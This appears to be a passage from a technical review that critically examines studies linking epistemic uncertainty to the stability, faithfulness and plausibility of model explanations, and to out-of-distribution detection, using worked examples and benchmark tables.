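With two equally common classes, the average prediction is about 0.5, so the feature scores add up to 0.48 for a prediction of 0.98 and to 0.02 for a prediction of 0.52. Unless large positive and negative scores cancel, the scores for the 0.52 prediction will be smaller and closer together. For example, three features might have scores of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for a confident prediction, and 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 for an uncertain one. If noise lowers the top score by 0.02 and raises the bottom score by 0.02, the confident ranking stays the same ($\tau$ = 1) but the uncertain ranking reverses ($\tau$ = −1).

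These two explanations are equally stable by the instability ratio $L(x)$ that Zhu and colleagues use, because their scores moved by the same amount. The better measure depends on what the user reads. Someone who looks only at the top feature would notice the reversal, but a user who sees that all three scores are close to zero might not mind it.

An explanation can also be stable and worthless. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index of reliability,

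$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average change in the explanation under small, harmless changes. A method that gave every input the same scores would have no change at all and earn a perfect 1. They say that the index complements tests of faithfulness and does not replace them.

One version of their index compares explanations of the same input from successive checkpoints or retrained copies of a model. That would be a more natural test for epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. In the earlier two-sensor example, the explanations from models A and B were each stable under noise but disagreed completely about which sensor mattered.

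### Whether uncertain explanations are less faithful

Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that explanations are less faithful where epistemic uncertainty is high. They selected the 50 inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 at random. In each input, they replaced the one to five features that SHAP ranked highest with their medians from the training data, then measured the squared change in the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a class's probability to that of its alternative). The change was much larger for the low-uncertainty inputs, which they take as a sign that SHAP had found features that mattered.

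But a confident prediction has further to fall. Consider a logistic regression whose log-odds are the sum of two contributions, each of which becomes 0 when its feature is set to the median:

| | Confident input | Uncertain input |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 3 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Log-odds | 4 | 0.4 |
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Squared change after removing the top feature | 9 | 0.09 |
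| Squared change after removing the other feature | 1 | 0.01 |

The explanation is exactly right for both inputs, yet the test makes the confident input's explanation look a hundred times better. A fairer test would compare features within the same input. In this example, removing the top feature changes the log-odds three times as much as removing the other feature, for both inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues use randomly chosen inputs as a baseline, but not randomly chosen features.

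Using log-odds was sensible because a drop from 0.9999 to 0.99 is almost invisible as a probability, even though the odds fall about a hundredfold. But log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, so they exaggerate changes for the most confident inputs. Neither scale corrects for the two groups' different starting values.

In their other test, they added up to ten columns of random numbers to the data for each real column and retrained the models. They calculated what share of the total SHAP score went to the real columns rather than the random ones. This share was consistently higher for inputs with low uncertainty than for inputs with high uncertainty.

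This may be a failure of the model rather than of the explanation. A forest trained on so many random columns will sometimes split on one by chance. If it did so for a particular input, an explanation that credits the random column is faithful. The result would then show that the model relies on chance splits where it is uncertain. That concerns support more than faithfulness, and it fits Zhu and colleagues' argument rather well.

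However, small scores could produce the same pattern. Suppose random columns contribute 0.05 to every prediction. If real columns contribute 0.45 to a confident prediction, their share of the total is 90%. If they contribute only 0.05 to an uncertain one, their share falls to 50%, although the model's use of the random columns hasn't changed.

### Removing the most uncertain inputs

Zhu and colleagues used ten small public datasets to explain a classifier that takes a vote among the seven nearest training examples. They estimated the instability ratio $L(x)$ for SHAP by trying 30 altered inputs within a distance of 0.1. They correlated this instability with aleatoric uncertainty, because they expected attributions to be less stable where classes mix. They then removed the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty and recalculated the correlation.

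| Uncertainty measure | Correlation rose | Correlation fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from nearest neighbours | 8 datasets | 0 | 2 |
| Distance to a class centroid | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy of an ensemble | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The correlation improved most, from −0.31 to 0.52, with the nearest-neighbour measure on a dataset of 178 wines (not the wine dataset that Mikriukov and colleagues used). It fell most, from 0.56 to 0.17, with the ensemble on iris flowers. Some of the rises are too small to matter. On sonar data, for example, the nearest-neighbour correlation went from −0.15 to −0.05, so aleatoric uncertainty did not predict instability before or after.

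These results show how well aleatoric uncertainty predicts instability among the inputs that remain, not whether explanations get worse as epistemic uncertainty rises. The correlation could rise whether the removed explanations were unusually unstable or unusually stable. Zhu and colleagues calculated $L(x)$ for every input, so they could have compared the removed 30% with the rest directly, but they don't report that comparison.

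The nearest-neighbour measure assigns little aleatoric uncertainty to an input with distant neighbours, because most of the mass goes to "any class". If such inputs had unstable explanations, they would lower the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability, and removing them would let it recover. The correlation did recover on the wine data, so the explanations were probably unstable for at least some of the removed wines.

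For inputs very far from all training examples, this classifier's explanations should instead be almost perfectly stable, even though no training examples support them. Moving such an input slightly will usually leave it with the same seven neighbours, so the prediction won't change and the SHAP scores will hardly change. A stability test on ordinary held-out data wouldn't show this, because none of those inputs are that far away.

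The choice of model may also partly explain why the nearest-neighbour measure did best. The measure and the classifier both used seven neighbours, so the uncertainty and the prediction came from much the same evidence. The ensemble measure came from a separate forest, which may have been uncertain about different inputs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that local measures are better at this task, but a different measure might do best if the model being explained were a forest or a neural network.

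They also didn't compare the results with those from removing 30% of the inputs at random. They tested whether the correlation after removal differed significantly from zero, but not whether removing the uncertain inputs significantly improved it.

Their other evidence from tabular data is a single example from a dataset that classifies glass by its chemical composition. They took the test example with the highest epistemic uncertainty and plotted it by the two features that SHAP ranked highest, barium and refractive index. It lay apart from the training examples, and they conclude that the two features don't represent it well. One could equally say that SHAP had identified what was unusual about the example, which an engineer would want to know.

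### A contrary result from text

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) found that uncertain predictions can have better explanations, at least by one measure. They trained five language models (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and OPT) to classify film reviews (SST-2), tweets (SemEval) and possible hate speech (HateXplain). In all three datasets, people had marked the words they considered important.

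They then corrupted up to 95% of the words in a text with seven kinds of noise. Some kinds were realistic, such as typing errors and synonyms. Others replaced words with a blank placeholder or an "unknown word" token, or swapped letters for digits or symbols, so that "artful" became "@r7ful".

For each text, they made saliency maps with four gradient methods and measured plausibility by how highly each map ranked the marked words. Their score is average precision, which is calculated by finding, for each marked word, the share of words ranked at or above it that were marked, and then averaging these shares. If people marked two words and the map ranks them first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. They estimated epistemic uncertainty by running each model repeatedly with dropout and calculating entropy. If that is the entropy of the averaged predictions, it also includes aleatoric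 uncertainty.

The table shows the rank correlation between this uncertainty and plausibility across individual texts that the models classified correctly. A rejection rule works only if this correlation is clearly negative. The ranges cover all five models and four saliency methods.

| Dataset | Texts with marked words | Without noise | With noise included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62 | −0.37 to 0.04 | −0.38 to −0.07 |
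| SemEval | 1,659 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain | 1,142 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

The film reviews were the only dataset where, as expected, the models' saliency maps agreed less with people as uncertainty rose. The evidence there is weak, because with 62 texts a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance. On the two larger datasets, the maps agreed better with people when the models were more uncertain, so withholding the most uncertain explanations would have made the remaining ones less plausible on average.

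The tweets also provide a real example of the problem with averages. As Marjanović and colleagues added noise, uncertainty generally rose and plausibility generally fell, much as uncertainty rose and stability fell in the tests on tabular data. Yet across individual texts, uncertainty and plausibility were positively correlated.

They suggest that the training data caused the difference. Tweets and hate-speech posts are full of misspellings and slang, unlike the film reviews. Models trained on such text may have learned to find the important words even when their uncertainty is high. In HateXplain, replacing letters with digits made the models less uncertain and the maps less plausible, which produces a positive correlation between uncertainty and plausibility. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate such spellings with hate speech, because some hateful posts in the training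 data used them to disguise insults. However, a follow-up check found that the saliency maps didn't favour the altered words, which counts against that idea.

Neither account fully explains the results, because the correlations were already positive without added noise, and on HateXplain they were stronger. The texts themselves could be the cause. Average precision depends on the share of words people marked. A random ranking scores about 0.68 on average if two of four words are marked, but only 0.22 if two of twenty are. If models tend to be less certain about short texts, or about texts in which people marked many words, uncertainty and plausibility would rise together for reasons unrelated to the quality of the saliency maps. The results for tweets slightly support this possibility. For BERT without noise, all eight correlations, from four saliency methods and two uncertainty measures,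 lie between 0.23 and 0.25, so the choice of map seems to have hardly mattered.

A larger obstacle is that plausibility differs from faithfulness. Suppose a model has learned that posts mentioning a certain username are usually hateful. A faithful map would highlight the username, but it would score badly on plausibility because people marked the insult instead. Marjanović and colleagues defend using plausibility by showing that corrupting the marked words hurt the models more than corrupting random words, so the models generally used the marked words. This makes plausibility a reasonable rough guide to faithfulness over a whole dataset, but it doesn't show that a particular plausible map is faithful, and a rejection rule applies to individual maps.

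People also disagree about which words matter in hate speech. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.46 for HateXplain, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, against 0.84 for a set of annotations on SST-2. The scores aren't quite comparable, because a language model proposed the SST-2 annotations and two people then checked them. Still, HateXplain provides the strongest evidence against the rejection rule, and its annotations are the least reliable of the datasets'.

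The contrary study concerns the plausibility of explanations in text, while the results on tabular data concern the stability of feature rankings, so they could both be right. The study does count against any general claim that explanations get worse as uncertainty rises. It also shows that some failures don't come with high uncertainty. On film reviews, replacing letters with digits sharply lowered BERT's accuracy with little or no rise in uncertainty, and the saliency maps were also less robust to that kind of noise than to most others. A rule that rejects inputs with high uncertainty would have let many of those explanations through.

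### Larger language models

The models that Marjanović and colleagues tested have between 110 million and 350 million parameters, which is small by current standards. No one appears to have repeated their test on larger models. Several studies relate some form of confidence to explanation quality in larger models, but they use total uncertainty or the model's own stated confidence, and the model itself wrote most of the explanations.

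Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, studied the written reasoning of five models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They mapped which earlier steps logically support each later step and the final answer. They then measured how much the model's prediction of the answer depended on the supporting steps ($D_2$) and how much it additionally depended on everything else it had written ($D_1$). Their unfaithfulness score is the second part as a share of the whole:

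$$\text{Unfaith} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

If the supporting steps account for 1.9 units of dependence and the rest for 0.1, the score is 0.1 out of 2.0, or 5%. The score for the final answer rose with the entropy of the model's predictions in every model and dataset, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. The score for the reasoning as a whole had no clear link to entropy. An uncertain answer was therefore a sign that the last step was less faithful, but it was of little use for judging the earlier steps.

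Part of the correlation for the final answer may come from the score itself. If a model is almost certain of its answer with or without the additional text, removing that text changes almost nothing, so $D_1$ is small whenever uncertainty is low.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, explained its answer and rated its own confidence. Other models then tried to predict how it would answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. A faithful explanation should make these predictions more accurate. When stated confidence was high, the explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, from 67.4% to 79.4%. The gain was 10.2 points at medium confidence and 4.5 points at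 low confidence.

The difference between high and medium confidence appeared in every proprietary model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. The smaller open models were less consistent, and for some, such as Qwen3-8B, explanations were more faithful at medium confidence than at high. Stated confidence did not predict whether the answers were correct. They were right 57% of the time at high confidence and 68% at low confidence. A rule based on stated confidence might therefore withhold explanations that are less faithful but whose answers are more often right.

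*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) also found that more confident explanations tended to be more faithful. Because the tested models' stated confidence was almost always 100%, the study instead estimated confidence by probing how their explanations varied.

*ViTaB-A* (2026) asked models that read both text and images to answer questions about tables and identify the cells that supported each answer. Neither internal probabilities nor stated confidence tracked how accurately the models picked those cells.

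## Whether high epistemic uncertainty picks out out-of-distribution inputs

Zhu and colleagues treat high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the model lacks training or that the input is out of distribution, and many researchers expect the same. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it, "exactly signalling the out of distribution setting". Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty can't identify out-of-distribution inputs, however well anyone measures it.

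### Measuring detection

To test a detector, researchers mix ordinary inputs with inputs from another source and check whether the second group gets higher uncertainty scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The false positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of ordinary inputs pass, so lower is better.

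Suppose 20 photographs of pets have uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 1.00, and four photographs of airplanes score 0.32, 0.62, 0.82 and 0.97. The airplanes score higher than 6, 12, 16 and 19 of the pets, respectively. The airplane therefore has the higher score in 53 of the 80 airplane-pet pairs, for an AUROC of 0.66. A threshold just above 0.95 accepts 19 of the 20 pets and three of the four airplanes, so the FPR@95 is 75%. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5 and an FPR@95 of about 95%.

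### Which label, or which source

A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right. According to Li and colleagues, detecting out-of-distribution inputs instead requires estimating whether an input came from a different distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about an in-distribution input that fits several labels, and confident about an out-of-distribution input that fits one label very well.

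ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, but a photograph often fits several of them. A picture of a desk, for example, may also show a keyboard and a mouse, which have their own classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such pictures and showed that models were much more uncertain about them than about other ImageNet pictures. The uncertainty scores barely distinguished these pictures from those in ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

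To show the opposite failure, they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs "truck", with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. Larger models make similar mistakes. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, every uncertainty score they tried did about as well as chance at detecting that the images were out-of-distribution.

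They also measured the share of out-of-distribution pictures that pass as normal (FPR@95), using 14 ImageNet models and three outside collections. The share averaged 66.5% with the highest class probability as the score, and more than 60% with three other common scores. Bigger models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, 83% of the pictures passed with a ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, and 56% passed with the largest model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

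When out-of-distribution pictures are rare, most of the flagged pictures will be ordinary, as in the earlier example with 10 airplanes among 1,000 pets. At an FPR@95 of 66.5%, only about 6% of the flagged pictures are out of distribution if one picture in 100 is, and 63% are if one in five is.

The results for text were worse. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs written about image captions, the FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than random scores. On pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, it was between 83% and 88%. But the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so this is covariate shift, and the model's high confidence on many of them may have been justified.

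All these scores measure a single network's predictive uncertainty, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a picture shows both a keyboard and a mouse, its label is uncertain because both labels are valid. That uncertainty is aleatoric, so an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty would be low for this picture. The result for cluttered pictures is therefore evidence against using confidence or entropy as a detector. It is evidence against using epistemic uncertainty only if the estimates fail to separate the two kinds, but the high correlations between estimates of each kind suggest that they often do fail.

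The dogs labelled as trucks are a more direct problem. If an ensemble's average prediction gives "truck" a probability of 0.999, the total uncertainty is 0.011 bits, and the epistemic part can't be higher than that. But the dog experiment used only one network, and others trained on the same cars and trucks might have labelled the dogs differently. An ensemble could then have identified them.

### What happens with unlimited data

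Li and colleagues separately argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. As a model is trained on more data, fewer settings of its parameters remain plausible. With unlimited data, only one remains and epistemic uncertainty disappears, yet the model can still receive out-of-distribution inputs. For example, a classifier trained on every possible picture of a cat or dog can still be given a picture of an airplane.

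They illustrate this with features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained a final layer on these features to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to get a distribution over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a model with fixed weights.

However, they plotted the highest class probability, not the epistemic part of the uncertainty. That probability has to approach its fixed-weight value as the distribution over weights narrows. The demonstration shows that Bayesian averaging makes less difference when there is more data, but not how well the epistemic part alone would have ranked the inputs.

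The argument also assumes that the data eventually determine every parameter. We can test this with the earlier machine whose two sensors always agreed in training. Suppose a linear model gives each sensor a weight, both weights have a prior variance of 1, and the measured outputs contain noise with a variance of 1. After $n$ examples, the epistemic variance of the prediction is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2/2}{1+2n/3} + \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2}$$

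The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second doesn't contain $n$ at all.

| Input | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8), an ordinary reading | 0.019 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| (3, 3), three times the usual maximum | 0.27 | 0.0027 | 0 |
| (1, 0), a failed sensor | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the failed sensor, the argument is wrong. The uncertainty stays, as in Young's formula, because the sensors never disagreed in training.

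The argument is right about the reading at (3, 3) when data are unlimited. The uncertainty disappears because the model assumes that the machine behaves linearly everywhere, and under that assumption the training data determine the output there. But for any finite number of examples, the variance at (3, 3) is 14 times as high as for the ordinary reading. AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank, so it wouldn't fall as the variances shrink, and a threshold recalculated as a percentile would keep flagging (3, 3). A classifier preserves this ranking less reliably, because converting scores to probabilities can reverse it far from the data, as happened with logistic regression.

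The argument doesn't apply to distance-based measures. Adding photographs of cats and dogs to the training set brings the nearest training examples closer to a new dog but not much closer to an airplane, provided the distance measure places airplanes far from cats and dogs.

Li and colleagues' criticism of distances concerns that condition. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because its training had never required it to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the features normally vary in each direction, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

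A distance-based score can fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs even when the features contain the necessary information, because many of the other features are irrelevant. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those combinations required examples of the out-of-distribution images, and the choice that worked best for one dataset made detection worse for others.

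### Replies and alternatives

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando extend the criticism in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*. They point out that disagreement within an ensemble of $M$ members cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 2.32 bits for five members, so inputs with very different degrees of shift may get similar scores. This limits how well the scores measure the degree of shift, but not necessarily how well they detect it. For example, if every airplane scored 2.32 bits and every pet scored 0, the scores would still separate the two groups perfectly.

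Their experiment is a stronger objection. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested them on a mixture in which 20% of the pictures were photographs of house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 pictures. When they discarded the most uncertain pictures, accuracy on the rest was lower if they measured uncertainty by epistemic uncertainty than if they used aleatoric uncertainty or the highest class probability. However, the networks were only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so high uncertainty was warranted for many of those pictures too.

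Aldomà and colleagues propose a third kind of uncertainty, domain uncertainty, based on how probable the input is under the training distribution. They acknowledge that this probability is hard to estimate for complex data such as images, and cite work in which generative models gave higher probabilities to images from outside the training distribution than to images from within it.

Li and colleagues object that even a perfect estimate wouldn't identify where an input came from. Take the earlier pair of bell curves, centred on 0 for the training data and on 2 for the new source. If the sources are equally common, the odds that a value $x$ came from the new one are

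$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{old})} = e^{2x-2}$$

The odds are about 55 to 1 in favour of the new source at $x = 3$ and about 3,000 to 1 against it at $x = -3$. But the two values are equally improbable under the training distribution, so a detector based on that probability gives them the same score. It would need information about the new source to tell them apart.

This objection matters less for judging explanations. Few training examples lie near −3 or 3, so an explanation has equally little support at either value. A measure that treats the two values alike correctly reflects this lack of support, even though it fails to distinguish their sources.

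Some methods train on examples from other sources. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and added a class for "anything else", using pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Training a classifier to be uncertain about a large set of outside pictures improved the detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift, where the model should ideally keep working. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes a similar approach, estimating the probability that each pixel of an image is out of distribution.

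Others defend using disagreement to detect out-of-distribution inputs but argue that the choice of formula matters. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty and found that the entropy difference best detected these inputs. Another of the measures counts only disagreement about the most likely class. If two ensemble members give "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, that measure is 0, while the entropy difference is 0.09 bits. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) also found entropy more suitable than variance for this task, using ensembles of boosted trees. These comparisons help in choosing a measure, but the best one can still detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly.

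Another response is to design methods whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) calls a method's variance distance-aware if it is lowest near the training data and increases further away. It tested eight methods on three clusters of points in a plane. Three of the methods had this property in both their class scores and their probabilities. One was SNGP, which changes how a network is built and trained so that its uncertainty increases with distance.

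Distances between learned features have also become popular again. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) cites work in which the distance to the nearest training examples gave state-of-the-art out-of-distribution detection. It also reports that training a network to pull each class tightly around its centre makes detection worse. This may be a problem for centroid-based measures like the one Zhu and colleagues use, because a network that maps all dogs to one point may map airplanes there too.

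*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) detects out-of-distribution inputs by measuring how far each input is from its counterfactual explanation, on the assumption that such inputs tend to be closer to the model's decision boundary than ordinary ones. A dog image that a network confidently labels "truck" would probably be far from the boundary, so this method could miss it for the same reason that a confidence score does.

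### Early successes

Some tests have had encouraging results. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on small pictures of clothing. The network was often about 99% sure that a shirt was an eight. They compared its confidence with a trust score, which uses only distances to training examples:

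$$\text{trust}(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

Trust scores were significantly lower for clothing than for digits, and they correlated strongly (about 0.78) with the network's average confidence over 100 dropout passes. Delaney and colleagues conclude that trust scores are a good proxy for out-of-distribution detection, but they compared only averages and distributions and did not report an AUROC.

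The trust score also has a weakness as a measure of missing data. Because it is a ratio of distances, a low score can mean either that an input is ambiguous or that it is far from the training data. An ambiguous digit at a distance of 3 from both the threes and the eights scores 1. A shirt at a distance of 30 from both also scores 1, although it is ten times as far from any training example.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) tested epistemic uncertainty more directly in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*. Their system, Risk Advisor, trains ten boosted-tree models to predict when another classifier will make a mistake, and measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the ten disagree. They applied it to four tabular datasets with a known distribution shift. The ranges below cover four types of classifier.

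| Training data | New group in the test data | AUROC of epistemic uncertainty | AUROC of trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wines | Red wines | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| White law students | Black law students | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.68 |
| Heart patients in Cleveland | Patients in three European countries | 0.54 to 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| Men in a census | Women in the same census | 0.48 to 0.57 | 0.42 |

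Epistemic uncertainty clearly detected the red wines but hardly detected the women. One possible reason is that a decision tree can't split on a column that never varies in training. If the census table included a column for sex, that column had the same value in every training row, so the trees could use only other differences between men and women. In the linear model of the two sensors, by contrast, a direction missing from the data kept its full prior uncertainty.

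The poor result for women may not be a failure from the user's point of view. Many women in the census probably had jobs, ages and education similar to those of men in the training data, so their explanations might have had considerable support, at least if sex made little difference to how those features relate to income.

### Current benchmarks

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) benchmarked 23 uncertainty methods. They tested networks trained on ImageNet with four collections of out-of-distribution images: two "near" ones, whose classes resemble ImageNet's, and two "far" ones, one of textures and one of plants and animals. They ran similar tests with CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROC for some of the methods.

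| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| One network with rescaled confidence | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
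| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

The credal wrapper, which turns several predictions into a set of plausible probabilities, had the best results in three of the four columns. In the fourth, the near ImageNet test, a related method scored highest, at 0.806. These results are far better than chance, but an AUROC of 0.83 means that in about one pair out of six, the model is more uncertain about the in-distribution image than about the out-of-distribution one.

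Epistemic uncertainty also added fairly little to what a single network provided. On ImageNet, the best methods improved on one ordinary network by 3 points in the near test and 5 points in the far test. Dropout made almost no difference. In the near test, rescaling one network's confidence, which doesn't use disagreement between models, worked slightly better than a deep ensemble.

The two methods that take distance into account did not solve the problem either. SNGP did worse than an ordinary network in all four tests, although it worked well on points in a plane. DDU, which measures how densely training examples fill the region around an input's features, did well on CIFAR-10 but much worse than an ordinary network on the near ImageNet test. The ImageNet result fits the objection that the features may not contain the information that distinguishes similar classes.

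Evidence from medical records is more favourable. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained an ensemble of five networks on intensive care records and tested whether it could detect newborns. The entropy difference had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for the ensemble's confidence, so isolating the epistemic part improved detection.

The same experiment shows why a large difference in averages can be misleading. On average, the variance of the predictions was 2.72 times as high for newborns as for the other patients, while the entropy difference was only 2.32 times as high. But the variance had a slightly lower AUROC (0.750) because it also varied more within each group. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that disagreement was 3.2 to 3.4 times as high for pictures from a new dataset as for familiar ones. A ratio like that is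 a good sign, but you can't tell from it how many new pictures a threshold would catch.

### Rulers and annotations in medical images

Medical images provide a more realistic test, because an image can be ordinary except for one foreign object. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested the networks on 478 images that contained these artefacts. The artefacts introduce covariate shift, since a ruler, for example, doesn't change the diagnosis.

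| Score | AUROC for detecting artefacts | AUROC for detecting wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| Epistemic uncertainty from dropout | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.62 |

The artefacts did not reliably raise uncertainty. To find out why, Anthony and Kamnitsas covered the artefact in each image with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and compared the predictions before and after. In some cases, the ruler or annotation had made the network more confident. They suggest that an artefact can resemble a pattern the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis, such as a certain arrangement of light and dark areas.

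Dropout may also be a weak test of epistemic uncertainty here. For one of the two network types, its results matched those from the entropy of a single network without dropout to three decimal places, so the repeated passes seem to have added no useful information. An ensemble did no better at detecting artefacts, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, but that test used the ensemble's average confidence as the score, not the disagreement among its members.

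The Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding the artefacts but worse at finding wrong diagnoses. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both kinds of score. They found that predictions that passed both checks were the most trustworthy, although more images failed. They also caution against judging a detector only by whether the remaining diagnoses are correct. Among the images with artefacts that passed the confidence check, a larger share were diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact. For such an image, the diagnosis would be correct, but a saliency map might highlight the ruler, for which the training images provide no support.

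Studies that flag inputs as possibly out of distribution do not always check where those inputs came from. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) applied dropout to Mexican COVID-19 records collected over several quarters. It flagged patients whose epistemic uncertainty was above the 95th percentile for the training period. The flagged patients accounted for most of the prediction errors, so the flag is useful for choosing which patients a doctor should review. But a model also makes errors on ambiguous patients from the training distribution, so a high error rate doesn't show that the flagged patients were out of distribution.

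### Out of distribution and unsupported

An input's source and its support are separate properties, and disagreement between models does not depend directly on either. The table gives an example of each combination of coverage and uncertainty, chosen so that the inputs with high uncertainty are in-distribution and those with low uncertainty are out-of-distribution.

| | Low epistemic uncertainty | High epistemic uncertainty |
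|---|---|---|
| Training examples nearby | An ordinary dog, photographed with a new type of camera: out of distribution, but supported | A pet that could be a cat or a dog, on which a forest's fully grown trees split evenly: in distribution and supported |
| No training examples nearby | An airplane that ten networks all label "dog": out of distribution and unsupported | A hairless cat photographed from behind, on which the networks disagree: in distribution, but unsupported |

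A rejection rule would show the explanations for the dog and the airplane and withhold the other two. It would be wrong in all four cases about whether the input is out-of-distribution, and right only for the dog and the hairless cat about whether the explanation is supported. The benchmarks show that out-of-distribution inputs are more often uncertain than ordinary ones, so in practice the rule would usually do better than it does in these four cases.

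An out-of-distribution benchmark would count the dog as a missed detection and the hairless cat as a false alarm, even though the rule handled both explanations correctly. AUROC on such a benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence about the rule. A direct test would have to classify inputs by how well the training data cover them, regardless of where they came from.

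## How far the flag has been tested against real distribution shift

A direct test of the claim needs inputs known to come from a different source, an uncertainty score for each input, and a separate measure of how good each explanation is. No published study seems to have combined all three. Some lack one of the three, and at least one study used the uncertainty score itself to decide which inputs were out of distribution.

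### One piece of glass and one digit

Zhu and colleagues support their rejection rule with two illustrations. One uses the glass data, which covers 214 pieces of glass in six classes. They randomly assigned 70% of the rows to training and the rest to testing, and measured uncertainty with non-specificity, which depends on the nearest training examples. The most uncertain test row, described earlier, lay apart from the training rows when they plotted it by its two top-ranked features, and they call it an outlier.

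The most uncertain test row comes from the same distribution as the others, because the data were split at random and it had a 70% chance of becoming a training example. One of the roughly 64 test rows will always be the most uncertain, and in such a small table it may well lie apart from the rest. The row is therefore poorly covered by the training data rather than out-of-distribution.

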